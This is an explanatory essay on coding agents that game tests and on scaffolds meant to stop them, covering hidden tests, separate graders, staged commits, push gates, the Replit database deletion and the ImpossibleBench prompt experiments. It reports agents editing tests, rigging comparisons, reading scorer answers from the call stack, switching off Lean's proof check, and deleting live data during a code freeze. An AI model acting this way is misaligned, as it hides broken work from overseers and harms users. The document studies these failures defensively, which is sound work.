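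An agent's code may be able to see tests that the agent never saw. When the test runs, it loads the date module, which can then inspect the running program. Houlamy and colleagues cite a case from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which a model's code searched Python's call stack (the record of which functions are currently running) and found the answer the scorer had already computed.

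The agent may also have tampered with the machine before the tests arrived. In one attack on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, the agent replaced a download utility. The test setup later called that utility, which installed a test runner that reported success every time, so the agent never needed to see a test. A program left running in the background could do similar damage, so *sudo L7* stops leftover processes before grading.

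Even so, hiding the grader's files is a simple measure that helps a lot. Zheng and colleagues found that most leaks of protected information came from files left in the agent's environment, and hiding the grader's files would have prevented nearly as many of these leaks as a separate grading environment.

### What an agent loses when it cannot see the tests

In the leap-year case, the agent can see from the visible test which dates fail, what the function returned and what it should have returned. If the test is hidden, the agent has only the bug report. If that report describes the problem only as date counts that are sometimes off by one, the agent has to work out that leap years are involved and guess when the fix is complete.

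In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) measured how much minimal feedback helps coding agents. They gave ten models 280 chains of 20 coding requests, with each request building on the agent's earlier work. After every request, hidden tests checked the work in a separate container that received only what the agent had committed to Git. The agent never learned the result. On average, the final code passed all its hidden tests in 51% of chains. When the researchers instead told the agent only that verification had failed, and allowed one attempt at repair, this rose to 59%.

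Agents fixed between a tenth and a third of their failures after the bare message, and between a quarter and a half when the message named the failing test. Their own judgement was a poor substitute for this feedback, since models reviewing finished code were right about its correctness only 53% of the time. The experiment studied honest mistakes, so it measures how much hiding tests hurts performance but not how much cheating it prevents.

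Feedback from hidden tests can also reveal their answers. If the developer uses one hidden date pair and reports "pass" or "fail" on every attempt, the agent can return 1, then 2, then 3 until it passes. Zheng and colleagues list this kind of probing among the attacks an evaluation must guard against. A developer can limit the replies, draw new dates each time, or let the agent see some tests and save others for the final check. Keeping some tests visible seems best for ordinary work, because a failing example is often the clearest description of a bug.

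### Grading in a separate environment

The strictest level runs the hidden tests on a second machine, which receives only the files that the developer has named. Harbor, a framework that both DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench use, lets the author of a task request this in its settings file. For the leap-year bug, the settings might be:

```toml
artifacts = ["/app/src/dates.py"]

[verifier]
environment_mode = "separate"
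```

This leaves behind the altered download utility, any background programs and edited tests, but also some honest work. According to Harbor, the verifier receives only the copied files and not running processes, so it can't check a task whose result is a working web server unless the agent can deliver the server as files. When Houlamy and colleagues moved two benchmarks to separate grading, they had to exclude these tasks, along with tasks that set a speed target or needed special system privileges.

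The list of files therefore matters as much as the second machine. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) generate a first version of the list automatically by running a known solution and recording which files it changes. They keep this version broad, so it usually includes the whole working folder. In one task, which was to fix a bug in the astronomy library Astropy, the grader received everything in `/app/`, including test files, so an agent could replace the real tests with its own even though grading ran in a clean environment. Their automated repair process then narrowed the list to the one source file that needed fixing and gave the grader its own tests.

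The leap-year project has the same weakness if the developer copies the whole project to the grading machine. A `conftest.py` that skips the failing test would be copied with the date module and take effect there. DeepSWE's separate verifier has a version of this problem because it applies the agent's entire patch, including any new files, before running the tests.

A list of files can also be too short. In another of Zeng and colleagues' tasks, a proposed repair to the grader accepted all 11 saved solutions. A fresh agent then solved the task honestly in a new way that needed one more file, and the grader rejected the solution because that file was not on the list. Without that trial, the repaired grader would have gone on to reject valid solutions.

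An agent can tamper with grading through a single file that the grader needs. Zheng and colleagues describe a task in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, where the grader rebuilt the agent's project from scratch in a clean environment. The agent submitted a "proof" that didn't prove the theorem, with a setting in its source code that switched off Lean's final check. The grader followed its procedure and gave full marks. No list of file names could have stopped this, because the grader needed the file that contained the setting.

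### Keeping the answers away from the submitted code

Ordinary source files pose a similar problem because the grader has to run them. In the Astropy task, narrowing the list did not stop the attacks. The next one replaced the tests' comparison function with one that did nothing, so every comparison passed.

SplitBench, the framework that Houlamy and colleagues built, deals with this by separating the running of the code from the marking. For the leap-year bug it would work like this:

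1. SplitBench copies the changed source file into a fresh environment that has no network connection and no answers.
2. A trusted program outside that environment, which they call the Oracle, sends in a list of date pairs.
3. A small adapter inside calls the function on each pair and returns the numbers, without judging them.
4. SplitBench checks that the reply has the expected format and size.
5. The Oracle compares the numbers with the right answers and decides whether the work passes.

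SplitBench assumes that the agent's code may take over the whole environment, including the adapter. If it does, it still has to send back the right numbers. A message that all tests passed has no effect, because nothing outside reads such a message, and the code can't look up the answers because they never enter the environment. Where a test draws random inputs, the Oracle can generate them from a secret number, so even an agent that has read the grading code can't prepare for particular dates. (For most DeepSWE tasks, SplitBench still accepts the old test runner's word on existing features, though it marks the new feature by its values.)

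The Oracle has no access to how the code produced its numbers, so if the tests are weak, a strange answer can pass. In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent must count the tokens in a dataset and write the total to a file. The test checks only that the right number appears somewhere in the file, and an agent passed by writing out every number below ten million.

### Staged commits

When a company uses an agent on its own product, the risk goes beyond misleading benchmark scores, because a bad change to the live system can break it for customers. A *staged commit* keeps the agent's work out of that system until the work passes a check. For the leap-year fix, the stages would be as follows.

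The agent works on its own copy of the repository, either a clone or a branch. It can edit anything there without changing the software people are running.

A program outside the agent's sandbox compares the result with the starting version and produces a diff listing every changed line. The program should not rely on the agent's Git settings, because an ignore rule could hide an edited file. *sudo L7* takes this precaution when it captures an agent's changes. If the agent has altered `tests/test_dates.py` as well as `src/dates.py`, a reviewer can see both edits together.

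The instructions for running the checks must come from somewhere the agent can't edit. Many projects store them in the repository, so an agent that can edit its branch can also change the file that lists which tests to run. The gate should take both that file and the tests from the protected main branch.

**Merge.** If the checks pass, a separate service merges the work. Only that service has credentials to change the main branch, so the server rejects any direct push from the agent.

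A scaffold can also run checks other than tests. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) turns a project's written instructions to agents into small programs, some of which can run on a diff before anyone accepts it. When a rule requires judgement, such as deciding whether one component is interfering with another's data, a language model reviews the change and the system issues a warning instead of blocking it. This is sensible because a false alarm from a check that blocks changes would stop honest work.

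Staged commits involve a different tradeoff from read-only files. An agent on its own branch can edit tests freely, which it sometimes needs to do, and a reviewer can accept or reject those edits later. Staging adds delay, and the result still depends on the checks.

### A push that waits for a scan

In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) built a gate for when code leaves the developer's machine. Their system, FORGE, records an agent's messages and tool calls, and which events could have influenced which others. Before each action, it checks that record against rules written in Datalog, a logic language in which every query on a finite record has a definite answer. They tried it on a coding agent in the VS Code editor.

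The main rule refuses a `git push`, which sends commits to a shared server, unless a passing security scan has followed every recent edit. If E is the set of edits and S the set of passing scans, FORGE allows the push only when

for every e in E, there is some s in S that comes after e.

The scan must come after the last edit, so an agent cannot scan clean code, add a vulnerability and then push.

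In the FORGE demonstration, a user asks the agent to add a search page to a small web service. The agent writes a database query that inserts the user's search text directly, which would let an attacker run database commands through the search box. The project's tests pass because none of them checks for this. When the agent attempts to push, FORGE finds an edit with no scan after it, blocks the push, and names the scan to run. The scan reports the vulnerability, the agent rewrites the query, and a second scan passes. A third scan checks for passwords and keys, and then the push goes through.

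FORGE checks only that the scanner has passed the code, not that the code is safe, so a fault the scanner misses will get through. A second rule blocks further edits once the agent has changed more than 1,000 lines without a passing scan, so that problems come to light before much other work depends on them.

Parts of the published rules look fragile. FORGE recognises a push by finding `git push` in the command's text, so a push inside a script could go undetected. The printed rule also accepts any scan whose result contains the letters "PASS", so a failing report that quoted a line containing `PASSWORD` would seem to qualify. Keeping the push credentials away from the agent would fix the first problem, because a push that avoided the rule would fail at the server. FORGE can already do something similar for web requests by adding the credentials itself after it approves the request.

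### Committing the version that passed

The push rule also doesn't ensure that the scanner checks the code Git sends. In the demonstration, the agent scans its working folder, but a push sends commits, which are saved versions of the project. The agent could commit the vulnerable query, correct the file without committing the correction, and then run the scan. The scan would pass, and because it came after both edits, the rule as described would let the agent push the vulnerable version.

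Security engineers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* flaw: a system checks something, which then changes before the system acts on it. Rashidi counts it among the recurring faults in agent security. The usual remedy is to check again immediately before acting. He reports that in the first study of these flaws in language-model agents, rewritten prompts, monitoring and tools that combine the check with the action together reduced them from 12% to 8% of runs.

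Code in Git allows a stronger remedy. Git computes each commit's identifier from its contents and history, so any change produces a different identifier. The gate can test one commit and then merge that commit by its identifier, instead of merging whatever is on the agent's branch. If the agent adds another commit after the tests pass, the merge leaves it out. This works because the gate can keep the version it tested from changing, which it can't do with a web page that somebody else controls.

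The main branch can change as well. Another developer may merge something while the agent's tests are running, and two changes that work separately can fail together. A careful gate therefore handles a candidate commit c as follows:

1. Record the main branch's current commit, m.
2. Build the combined version, r, from m and c.
3. Run the checks on r.
4. Make r the new main version only if the main branch is still at m. Otherwise, start again.

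The version that goes live is then exactly the version that passed.

### What a rollback can and cannot undo

Checks miss things, so a staged system also needs a way to undo changes. Rashidi's survey describes several. DeltaBox saves only the differences between successive states of an agent's environment, so it can restore an earlier state within milliseconds. Another design groups an agent's actions into transactions that either complete or change nothing, and its developers report that every rollback in their tests succeeded. YoloFS works in the file system, where it stages an agent's changes and keeps snapshots for correcting them.

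All of these restore things the system has a copy of. An edit to `dates.py` on the agent's branch is easy to undo. A merge to the main branch is fairly easy to undo if nobody has built on it. Palumbo and colleagues put their gate at the push because code on a shared server can flow into automated builds and other people's software. Reverting the code on the server does not remove those copies. If the push contained a password, the owner has to change it.

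Restoring a snapshot of the agent's machine can't unsend an email, reverse a bank transfer or cancel an order to a supplier, so these actions have to be checked before they happen. The closest equivalent of a branch is a draft. The agent puts the message in an outbox, and a separate service sends exactly that text after a person or a rule has approved it. A developer can be fairly relaxed about what an agent does to a copy of a repository while being strict about the few tools that affect people or systems outside the developer's control.

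Backups need their own protection. An agent that can delete a database may also be able to delete its snapshots, unless they are stored in an account the agent can't reach.

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 an agent made by Replit, whose service builds software from users' descriptions, deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a customer and the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), Lemkin said the agent did this despite his instructions not to change any code without permission. In posts reproduced by The Stack, he wrote that it happened during a code freeze.

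Some of the more dramatic details, such as the agent's alleged lies, rest on Lemkin's account, but the company confirmed the deletion. In a 20 July post that NDTV quotes, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent working in development (the copy where programmers try things out) had deleted data from the database in production (the system that customers use). He called this "Unacceptable and should never be possible".

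The freeze was only an instruction, so the scaffold still permitted the deletion. Masad said that in response Replit had begun to separate development and production databases automatically "to prevent this categorically", and that staging environments would follow. Fortune (2025) also reports improvements to rollback and a planning-only mode, which lets users discuss changes with the agent without risking live code.

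Fortune reports that the agent told Lemkin a rollback would not work in this case, but he recovered the data manually. Masad said that Replit kept backups and could restore a project's entire state with one click. Users should be able to find out whether a backup exists without depending on the agent that deleted the data.

Separating the development and production databases stops an agent in development from deleting live data directly, as long as it has no credentials for the production system. The agent can still delete live data indirectly through a *migration*, a script that often comes with a new version of a program and changes the database's structure to match. If an agent writes a migration that deletes a column of customer records, it destroys only test data in development, but the ordinary release process will then run it in production. A staging environment with a realistic copy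 of the data gives someone a chance to notice the missing column first.

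## The case that an agent which searches will find another route

Every barrier described so far leaves some shortcut open. A read-only test folder doesn't stop the agent from writing code that special-cases the tested dates, and a separate grading machine still has to run the file the agent wrote. People who favour removing the option see these gaps as work still to do. Sceptics expect new gaps to keep turning up, because the agent needs only one route that the designer failed to close.

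Shingo's workers wanted to do the work correctly, so a dish that exposed a forgotten spring helped them. An agent trying to make the tests pass has no such reason to welcome a barrier. When the scaffold returns an error, the agent may try something different in its next tool call. Developers value this persistence when the agent's code fails to compile, but they can't easily switch it off when a sandbox blocks a shortcut.

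Training can also act as a search. A single run may contain only one attempt at a shortcut, but training includes a great many runs. If a barrier blocks one shortcut, training will reinforce another once it occurs in some run.

### Slips and violations

The psychologist James Reason studied industrial accidents. In *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, a chapter of his book *The Human Contribution*, he traces his interest in rule-breaking to the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. The operators made one serious slip, letting the reactor's power fall below their target, but they also deliberately shut down one safety system after another so that engineers could repeat an electrical test. Reason called these deliberate acts violations to distinguish them from accidental errors. A person who commits a violation usually means to break the rule but not to cause the harm that sometimes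 follows.

Slips come from lapses of attention or memory, but Reason traces many violations to the rules themselves. After an accident, managers tend to forbid whatever action contributed to it, so the rules permit fewer actions over the years, though the job may require as many as before. British Rail's rule book, for example, forbade shunters to stay between wagons while an engine pushed them together, a practice that killed shunters every year. But some couplings were so short that a shunter could connect them only while the impact compressed the buffers, so he had to stand between the wagons.

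People also break rules just to save effort. Reason's example is a city park where people left the architect's paths and wore muddy tracks across the grass between the bus stop and the station. A fence across one of those tracks would stop anyone who had wandered off the path by mistake, but people taking the shortcut on purpose would probably wear a new track around it.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

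Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in an online reference on AI alignment, gives a more general version of this argument. It imagines an AI with the goal of making people happy. At first the AI tells jokes and helps people take out the garbage. Then its programmers give it more computing power, and it starts planning to give people heroin. They add a large penalty for that, so it turns to cocaine. They penalise every prohibited drug, and it looks into inventing a new one. They penalise forcing any psychoactive drug on anyone, and it plans to build a separate machine to do it, then to pay humans to do it, then to run an advertising campaign for voluntary heroin use. Each penalty works until the AI becomes capable enough to think of more options.

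In the notation used earlier, P is the set of action sequences that the scaffold permits. Let V(s) be how well a sequence s scores by the agent's own criterion, and let K be the set that a new barrier removes. Before the barrier, the agent picks the s in P with the highest V(s). Afterwards it picks

the s with the highest V(s) among those in P but not in K.

When a behaviour is banned, the agent's next choice will often resemble it, because similar sequences of actions are likely to score well for the same reason. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* points out that the banned behaviour probably came up because it scored highly on the measure the agent was maximising.

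In Arbital's story the programmers change the AI's goals, whereas a scaffold removes options and leaves the goals alone. A scaffold's barrier is firmer in one respect, because an agent can't get past a blocked write by deciding that the benefit outweighs the penalty. But in both cases the agent keeps searching through the options that remain.

Arbital gives three preconditions for the problem. First, the AI has to be searching, so that when one option fails it may come across another that meets the same criterion. Second, the domain has to be too rich for anyone to list all the neighbours of a forbidden option. In tic-tac-toe, a designer can forbid the centre square and check that none of the other squares works almost like the centre, but nobody can do that for chemistry or Python programs. Third, the designers must lack an exact definition of what they want. Chess is a rich domain, but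 a chess program has an exact test for a won game, so its programmers don't have to keep patching it.

An agent with a shell fairly clearly meets the first two conditions. Whether it meets the third depends on the verifier. A handful of tests is a poor definition of a correct date function, so some wrong programs will always pass. Lean's proof checker comes much closer to an exact definition of a valid proof, so patching might eventually end there. But the agent that switched off Lean's final check from inside its own source file got full marks, so the definition has to cover the checker's settings too.

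One commenter on the Arbital page objected that nobody sensible would build such a system, because maximising a goal while ruling out bad solutions with ad hoc penalties "looks totally doomed". The commenter said designers should avoid maximising an explicitly defined goal in the first place. This advice seems right, but the prediction that nobody sensible would build such a system has held up less well, since developers do train coding agents on an explicit measure, passing tests, and then patch the shortcuts that result.

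### A model with three shortcuts

The same barrier can affect slips and searching very differently, as a small example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a task's tests draw random inputs, so hard-coding the answers doesn't work. Honest work takes 8 steps. As for shortcuts, weakening the test file takes 2 steps, adding a `conftest.py` that skips the test takes 5, and writing source code that alters the test runner in memory takes 9.

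Suppose first that a worker takes these routes only by accident, on 3%, 2% and 1% of tasks respectively, or 6% in total. If the developer locks the test file, the 3% disappears and the other two rates stay the same, so the total falls by half, to 3%.

Now imagine an agent that always takes the cheapest route available. It weakens the test every time. When the developer locks the test file, it adds a `conftest.py` every time, so the rate of cheating is still 100%. It does honest work only when the developer has closed both of the shortcuts that cost less than 8 steps. In general, if h is the cost of honest work, the agent is honest only when

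h < the cost of the cheapest open shortcut.

A harder task can make a shortcut worthwhile again even if the barriers stay the same. For example, if honest work takes 16 steps and tampering with the test runner takes 9, the agent again has a reason to tamper.

| Shortcuts closed | Accidental rate | Searching agent, honest work costs 8 | Searching agent, honest work costs 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | Weakens the test | Weakens the test |
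| Test file | 3% | Adds `conftest.py` | Adds `conftest.py` |
| Test file and `conftest.py` | 1% | Honest | Tampers in memory |
| `conftest.py` and memory | 3% | Weakens the test | Weakens the test |
| All three | 0% | Honest | Honest |

The number of shortcuts closed is a poor predictor of how much a searching agent will cheat. Closing the two that take the most effort doesn't reduce cheating, while closing the two that take the least stops it completely, at least on the easier task. A developer who counted only edits to the test file would also be misled, because that count would fall to zero once the first lock was in place, even if the agent still cheated in other ways.

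Real agents probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose the agent searches in 10% of runs and only slips in the rest. On the easier task, the overall rate starts at 15.4%. Locking the test file lowers it to 12.7%, and blocking `conftest.py` as well lowers it to 0.9%. So a small drop after the first barrier doesn't rule out searching, or mean that the second barrier will also have little effect. On the harder task, the rate after both barriers would be 10.9%, so the harder tasks in the Reward Hacking Benchmark, which tests how often agents take shortcuts, are especially interesting.

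The model is simplified. Language models don't count steps before acting, an agent may not know that a route exists, and it might be penalized if caught. The model helps separate two questions that people often confuse: how many routes a barrier closes, and whether the remaining ones still take less effort than the work.

### Guards on German machines

An interlock on a machine door is a clear example of a forcing function, and the people it stops sometimes have a strong reason to get past it. In 2003, researchers from Germany's industrial accident insurers began studying how often workers defeat such devices and why. *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006), published by the insurers' federation, HVBG, gives the full results, and *Bypassing and Defeating Protective Devices of Machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006) summarises them in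 English.

The researchers ran two surveys in metalworking. The first produced 940 questionnaires, about 65% of them from inspectors and safety specialists. On average, respondents estimated that workers had permanently defeated 14% of protective devices and temporarily defeated another 23%. The total of 37% is an estimate, though people often quote it as a count. Safety specialists employed by companies gave a lower total, just under a third.

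For the second survey, inspectors filled in a detailed questionnaire whenever they found a defeated device on a factory visit or an employee told them about one. The 202 cases they recorded can't show how common tampering is, because all of them involved it, but they are much better evidence of why people did it. The researchers also warn that inspectors were more likely to notice a visible bypass than a change to software.

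Of the 100 machines that people had tampered with for automatic operation, 60 had no safe way to make the manual interventions the work required. Of the 82 machines in special modes, such as setting up, 63 had no safe way either. Lüken and colleagues conclude that on some machines nobody could use certain operating modes without tampering. The people working on those machines were in the same position as the British Rail shunters.

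In one case, the operator of a milling machine that finished large moulds had to bring the cutter to its starting point by eye, inside a hollow in the mould, but couldn't see well enough through the window in the closed door. The machine had a setting-up mode for working with the door open, but it limited the cutter to 50 revolutions per minute, and the cutter needed at least 5,000 or it would break on contact with the metal. The door interlock used a switch and a separate actuator that enters the switch when the door closes. Somebody had left an actuator in the switch permanently, so the machine ran at full speed with the door open. Unlike the nut feeder at General Motors, people in German workshops deliberately fooled their sensors, and in 18% of the reported methods they bridged the switch with some other object.

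Tampering took about 12 minutes on average, and roughly three-quarters of cases required no special tool or key. Makers of these switches told the researchers privately that they sold far more actuators than switches. The relevant European standard did require interlocks to resist easy bypassing, defined as bypassing by hand or with a readily available object such as a screw, a coin or a piece of sheet metal. A similar standard for coding agents would have to treat a complete programming language as a readily available object.

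The other cases are harder to excuse, because forty of the machines in automatic operation did have a safe way of working and people defeated their guards anyway. They commonly complained that the guard slowed the work or blocked the view. Many people also left a bypass in place after the job that had prompted it. In the terms of the model, they could choose between an easy shortcut and honest work that was slow but possible.

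Apfeld and colleagues expected that as long as people had to get round a machine's guards to run it, countermeasures would only change how they did so. This is very close to the idea of the nearest unblocked strategy, though they were not writing about AI. They based this judgement on their cases and didn't test it by closing one route and recording what workers did next. They also suspected that stricter European rules, binding from 1995, had made matters worse by leading manufacturers to "wall up" their machines. The evidence for this is thin. Most of the machines in the sample were fairly new, but we can't tell whether newer machines were tampered with more often without knowing how many of each age were in use.

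### Barcodes away from the patient

Nurses' workarounds are a useful comparison because nurses share the hospital's aim of giving each patient the right drug. In a barcode medication system, the nurse scans the patient's wristband and the drug's packaging, and the computer warns if they don't match the prescription.

In *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008) studied five American hospitals between 2003 and 2006. They watched nurses give medication, interviewed staff, sat in on meetings, took part in one hospital's analysis of how the process could fail, and examined computer logs. They used several methods because people don't readily admit to workarounds, and they counted only workarounds that somebody had seen, reported or documented.

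The researchers found 15 kinds of workaround. Some nurses printed extra copies of patients' wristband barcodes and stuck them on door frames, carts or the scanner itself, or wore them on their sleeves. Some scanned one package several times instead of scanning each package in the dose. Others switched off the audible alarm. The system could establish only that somebody had scanned a certain barcode. Its designers treated that as proof that the nurse was beside the patient, but scanning a copy on the door frame also passed the check.

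The researchers also identified 31 causes, and most of those they emphasise are practical problems rather than laziness. Patients chewed or soaked their wristbands. Labels tore, batteries ran down, the wireless connection dropped out, and some drugs arrived with no barcode. Carts were too big for the rooms or had to stay plugged in, so the alarm might be in the corridor while the nurse was at the bedside.

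The logs covered 307,698 administrations of medication at four of the hospitals in December 2005. Nurses overrode the system for 10.3% of the medications they charted and for 4.2% of the patients. These figures don't measure how often nurses used the 15 workarounds. The system allows overrides and records a reason for each, and many had an innocent explanation such as a torn label. Scanning a copied wristband looks like an ordinary successful scan, so it wouldn't appear among the overrides. Counting refused tool calls to measure an agent's cheating has the same problem, because a successful way round the barrier produces no refusal.

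None of this shows that hospitals would be safer without barcodes. Koppel and colleagues accept that barcode systems may reduce errors, though they thought the evidence was unclear at the time. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, a recent review of qualitative studies, finds that the systems improve accuracy, but that a poor fit with clinical work can easily undermine the gains. But the evidence suggests that shared goals aren't enough to keep people from getting round a barrier. The nurses agreed with the purpose of the check, and many still found another route when it got in the way of the next patient's medicine.

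### Grout's caveats

John Grout, who co-wrote the tutorial that describes the spring dish and the nut welder, supports mistake-proofing. But he gave a whole chapter to its limitations in *Mistake-Proofing the Design of Health Care Processes*, a book published by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality.

Grout's most serious caveat is that mistake-proofing devices can themselves fail. Two heart patients died at one hospital in January 2002 because staff had plugged an oxygen regulator into an outlet for nitrous oxide. Pins on the regulator should have made this impossible, but one had broken off. Grout calls such a fault a latent error, because nobody notices it until the safeguard is needed. He recommends designing devices to fail harmlessly, like truck brakes that engage when they lose air pressure. A coding agent's sandbox follows the same principle if it blocks commands when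 it can't enforce its policy.

Grout also shows why an imperfect device can still be very useful. In his example, a device fails 1% of the time, and the chance that the error and the failure coincide is 0.0005, a hundredth of the risk without the device. This calculation works for slips, because forgetting something is unrelated to whether the device is broken, but it can badly understate the risk from an agent that keeps trying. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting through, an agent that makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). If the gap is permanent, such as a folder that the designer forgot to protect, the agent can use it every time once it has found it.

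A device may also move an error to a different place. In some jet engines, each fan blade has a set screw of a slightly different size, so a mechanic can't fit a blade in the wrong position. The machine shop that makes the hub now has to get every hole right. Grout thinks such a move can still be worthwhile if the error is easier to detect or less harmful in the new place, or if fewer interruptions occur there. Similarly, an agent that can no longer edit the tests and special-cases the answers instead has still cheated, but the evidence is now in the source file, where a reviewer is likely to look.

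People tend to remove devices that slow their work. Grout mentions an unscientific survey of manufacturing workers who owned table saws, most of whom had taken off the blade guard because it got in the way. American drivers also disabled the seat-belt interlocks of the 1970s. Too many devices can also confuse an honest user. A toy for casting metal charms had so many safety locks that when it stopped, children couldn't work out which condition they had failed to meet. Similarly, an agent that receives the same "permission denied" for a forbidden shortcut and for a misconfigured folder can't tell which it has hit, and may try alternatives for good reasons.

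Grout also worries that people around the device may take more risks because they trust it, as when drivers with anti-lock brakes go faster in bad weather, and that they may lose the skill to notice when something is wrong. A developer might similarly stop reading the agent's changes because the tests are locked.

### Closing a channel and removing the reason

People who favour removing the option can accept most of this and still disagree with the conclusion. The programmers in Arbital's story kept naming forbidden acts, and there is always a similar act that such a list leaves out. A designer can instead block a whole kind of access. In the three-shortcut model, a rule against editing the test file removes one route, while an allowlist that makes only `src/` writable removes both of the easy ones. Any program that tries to write elsewhere in the project will then fail, however long the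 agent searches.

Arbital's own conclusion supports this reply, since it recommends that AIs work within a conservative set of approved strategies rather than use any strategy that isn't blacklisted. The second precondition also looks like less of a problem. Nobody can list all the programs that an agent might write, but a sandbox's designer can list the folders the agent may change, the hosts it may contact and the files that leave the machine.

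German engineers suggested the same idea for machine doors. An operator can defeat a two-part door switch by leaving a spare actuator in it. Apfeld and colleagues suggest considering a switch built into the hinge, which people usually can't bypass easily. They also suggest having the machine's controller check that the door signal changes when it should, so that the machine stops if the door never seems to open.

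But a designer can't close the channel that carries the agent's work. A coding agent has to deliver code, and the third shortcut in the model is code in the file that the agent is supposed to change. Keeping the answers and the verdict outside the environment where that code runs, as SplitBench does, would close this shortcut, but wrong code could still pass the tests. So the reply is strong for shortcuts that tamper with something outside the task and much weaker for those that exploit a poor definition of the task.

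The German researchers put a different remedy first. In KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012), Ralf Apfeld, who co-wrote the study, advises manufacturers to design machines that give people as little reason as possible to defeat the guards, then to make defeating them harder, and then to detect it. In the model, this means lowering h. If honest work took 4 steps instead of 8, locking the test file would be enough, because the next shortcut takes 5. Reason similarly thinks managers should concentrate less on stiffer penalties than on writing procedures that describe the quickest way to do the job. In a study he cites of 182 workers on a North Sea platform, a model based on supervision and punishment explained 20% of the variation in rule-breaking, while one that included the opportunity to work in a better way explained 64%. The comparison makes the second model look better than it should, though,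 because another of its four factors was how likely people thought they were to break the rules.

Safety engineers have since made this advice more systematic. *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* describes a checklist of 72 possible incentives to bypass a guard, which safety staff tried out on machines at four companies. The incentives include guards that hide the work or slow it down, and tasks that nobody can do with the guard in place. A scaffold's designer could check each restriction for similar incentives before trying to make it harder to bypass.

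It is hard to tell whether the approach has reduced tampering. DGUV's *Aktuelle Zahlen zum Manipulationsgeschehen* reports a survey that the insurers' successor organisation ran from 2020 to 2022, after regulations and standards had begun to address incentives. Its 839 respondents estimated that people had tampered with guards on 27.2% of machines, permanently on 10% and temporarily on 17.2%. Of the respondents, 57.3% thought the problem had diminished over the previous decade. The drop from 37% is encouraging but weak evidence, because the earlier figure was a share of devices in metalworking, the later one is a share of machines across many industries, and both are opinions.

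Removing the reason to cheat can also create a new way to cheat. Standards for some machines now provide a "process observation" mode, which lets an operator watch the work with reduced protection when no other method will do. Apfeld and colleagues found that people often misused this mode where it existed. A scaffold that lets an agent change a test after declaring it faulty would run the same risk, because the agent could declare a good test faulty.

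## The case for instructions, training and a way to stop

An agent that finds a faulty test can report the fault and stop, leaving the test unchanged and earning no credit. The third view holds that developers should mainly try to produce agents that do this, because a barrier limits an agent's actions without changing its aim. The agent also can't tell from an error such as "permission denied" what the developer wants it to do instead.

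The British Rail shunters and the milling machine operator could not do their jobs within the rules either, but a person in that position can complain to a manager. A coding agent often works in a loop where a failed attempt leads only to another attempt. Developers can try to change its behaviour through instructions or training, or build a way to stop into the scaffold.

### Tests that contradict the task

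The most informative experiment on instructions and ways to stop is in *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, October 2025). It gave coding agents tasks that were impossible to pass honestly, then varied the instructions and the agents' access to the tests.

The tasks came from two existing benchmarks. LiveCodeBench supplied 103 hard programming puzzles, each solved by writing a single function, and SWE-bench supplied 349 issues from real Python projects. A language model then made two versions of each task by altering the tests so that they contradicted the task description. In the leap-year case, where the right answer is 2, the *one-off* version would make the test expect 3. The *conflicting* version would keep the line that expects 2 and add another that expects 3 for the same two dates.

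A correct function fails both versions. An agent can pass only by writing wrong code, rigging the comparison or changing the test. The instructions told agents to prioritize the description over the tests, so the researchers could count every pass as cheating without judging each case.

They also checked the altered SWE-bench tests by running them against each project's real fix and against the unrepaired code. They threw out the 8.8% of one-off alterations and 3.4% of conflicting ones that let either pass. They couldn't do this for the puzzles, which come without standard solutions.

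The study tested eight models, all from 2025 or earlier. They could read and edit the tests, although the prompt forbade editing. They could also submit up to ten times and see what had failed. Even under a strict prompt, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of the one-off puzzles.

Editing the tests accounted for over 79% of the cheating by Claude models and Qwen3-Coder on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods. One test in Django, a web framework, required one value to equal two different strings, so GPT-5 wrote a class whose objects count as equal to any string. Claude Sonnet 3.7 passed another contradictory test by counting the calls to a function and returning a different answer on the second call.

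"Cheating" is too strong a word for some of these passes. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) object in *CheatBench*, a later benchmark of cheating by AI agents, that contradictory tests can prompt an agent to make repairs it openly discloses. One example from Zhong and colleagues seems to fit. Sonnet 3.7 reversed an altered line in a test for scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, and explained in a comment why the line could not be right. The edit appears to have restored the original test. Although Sonnet disobeyed a clear instruction, and a developer would have wanted to hear about the problem first, it did not disguise bad code. The objection is much weaker when an agent passes a test by using an object that equals every string.

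### Four prompts

Zhong and colleagues tried four prompts on the conflicting puzzles. All four included the same capitalised ban on modifying the tests.

- Prompt A asked the model to implement the function as specified and pass all the tests.
- Prompt B left out the part about passing the tests.
- Prompt C asked the model to evaluate the tests critically and explain any flaws, and told it that a correct implementation mattered more than passing flawed tests.
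- Prompt D told the model to stop and explain if it found a flawed test, and not to shape its code to pass.

Changing the prompt cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%. GPT-5 and o3 both cheated more than 85% of the time under prompts A and B, and o3 still cheated 33% of the time under prompt D. Performance on the original puzzles did not differ statistically significantly between prompts.

Prompt D bans a wider range of shortcuts and also gives the model something to do instead. The experiment doesn't separate those two changes, so either could explain most of the improvement. The ban on editing tests doesn't explain it, since the prompts with the highest cheating rates also contained that ban. A model can obey it and still special-case the answers, just as it can when the test file is read-only.

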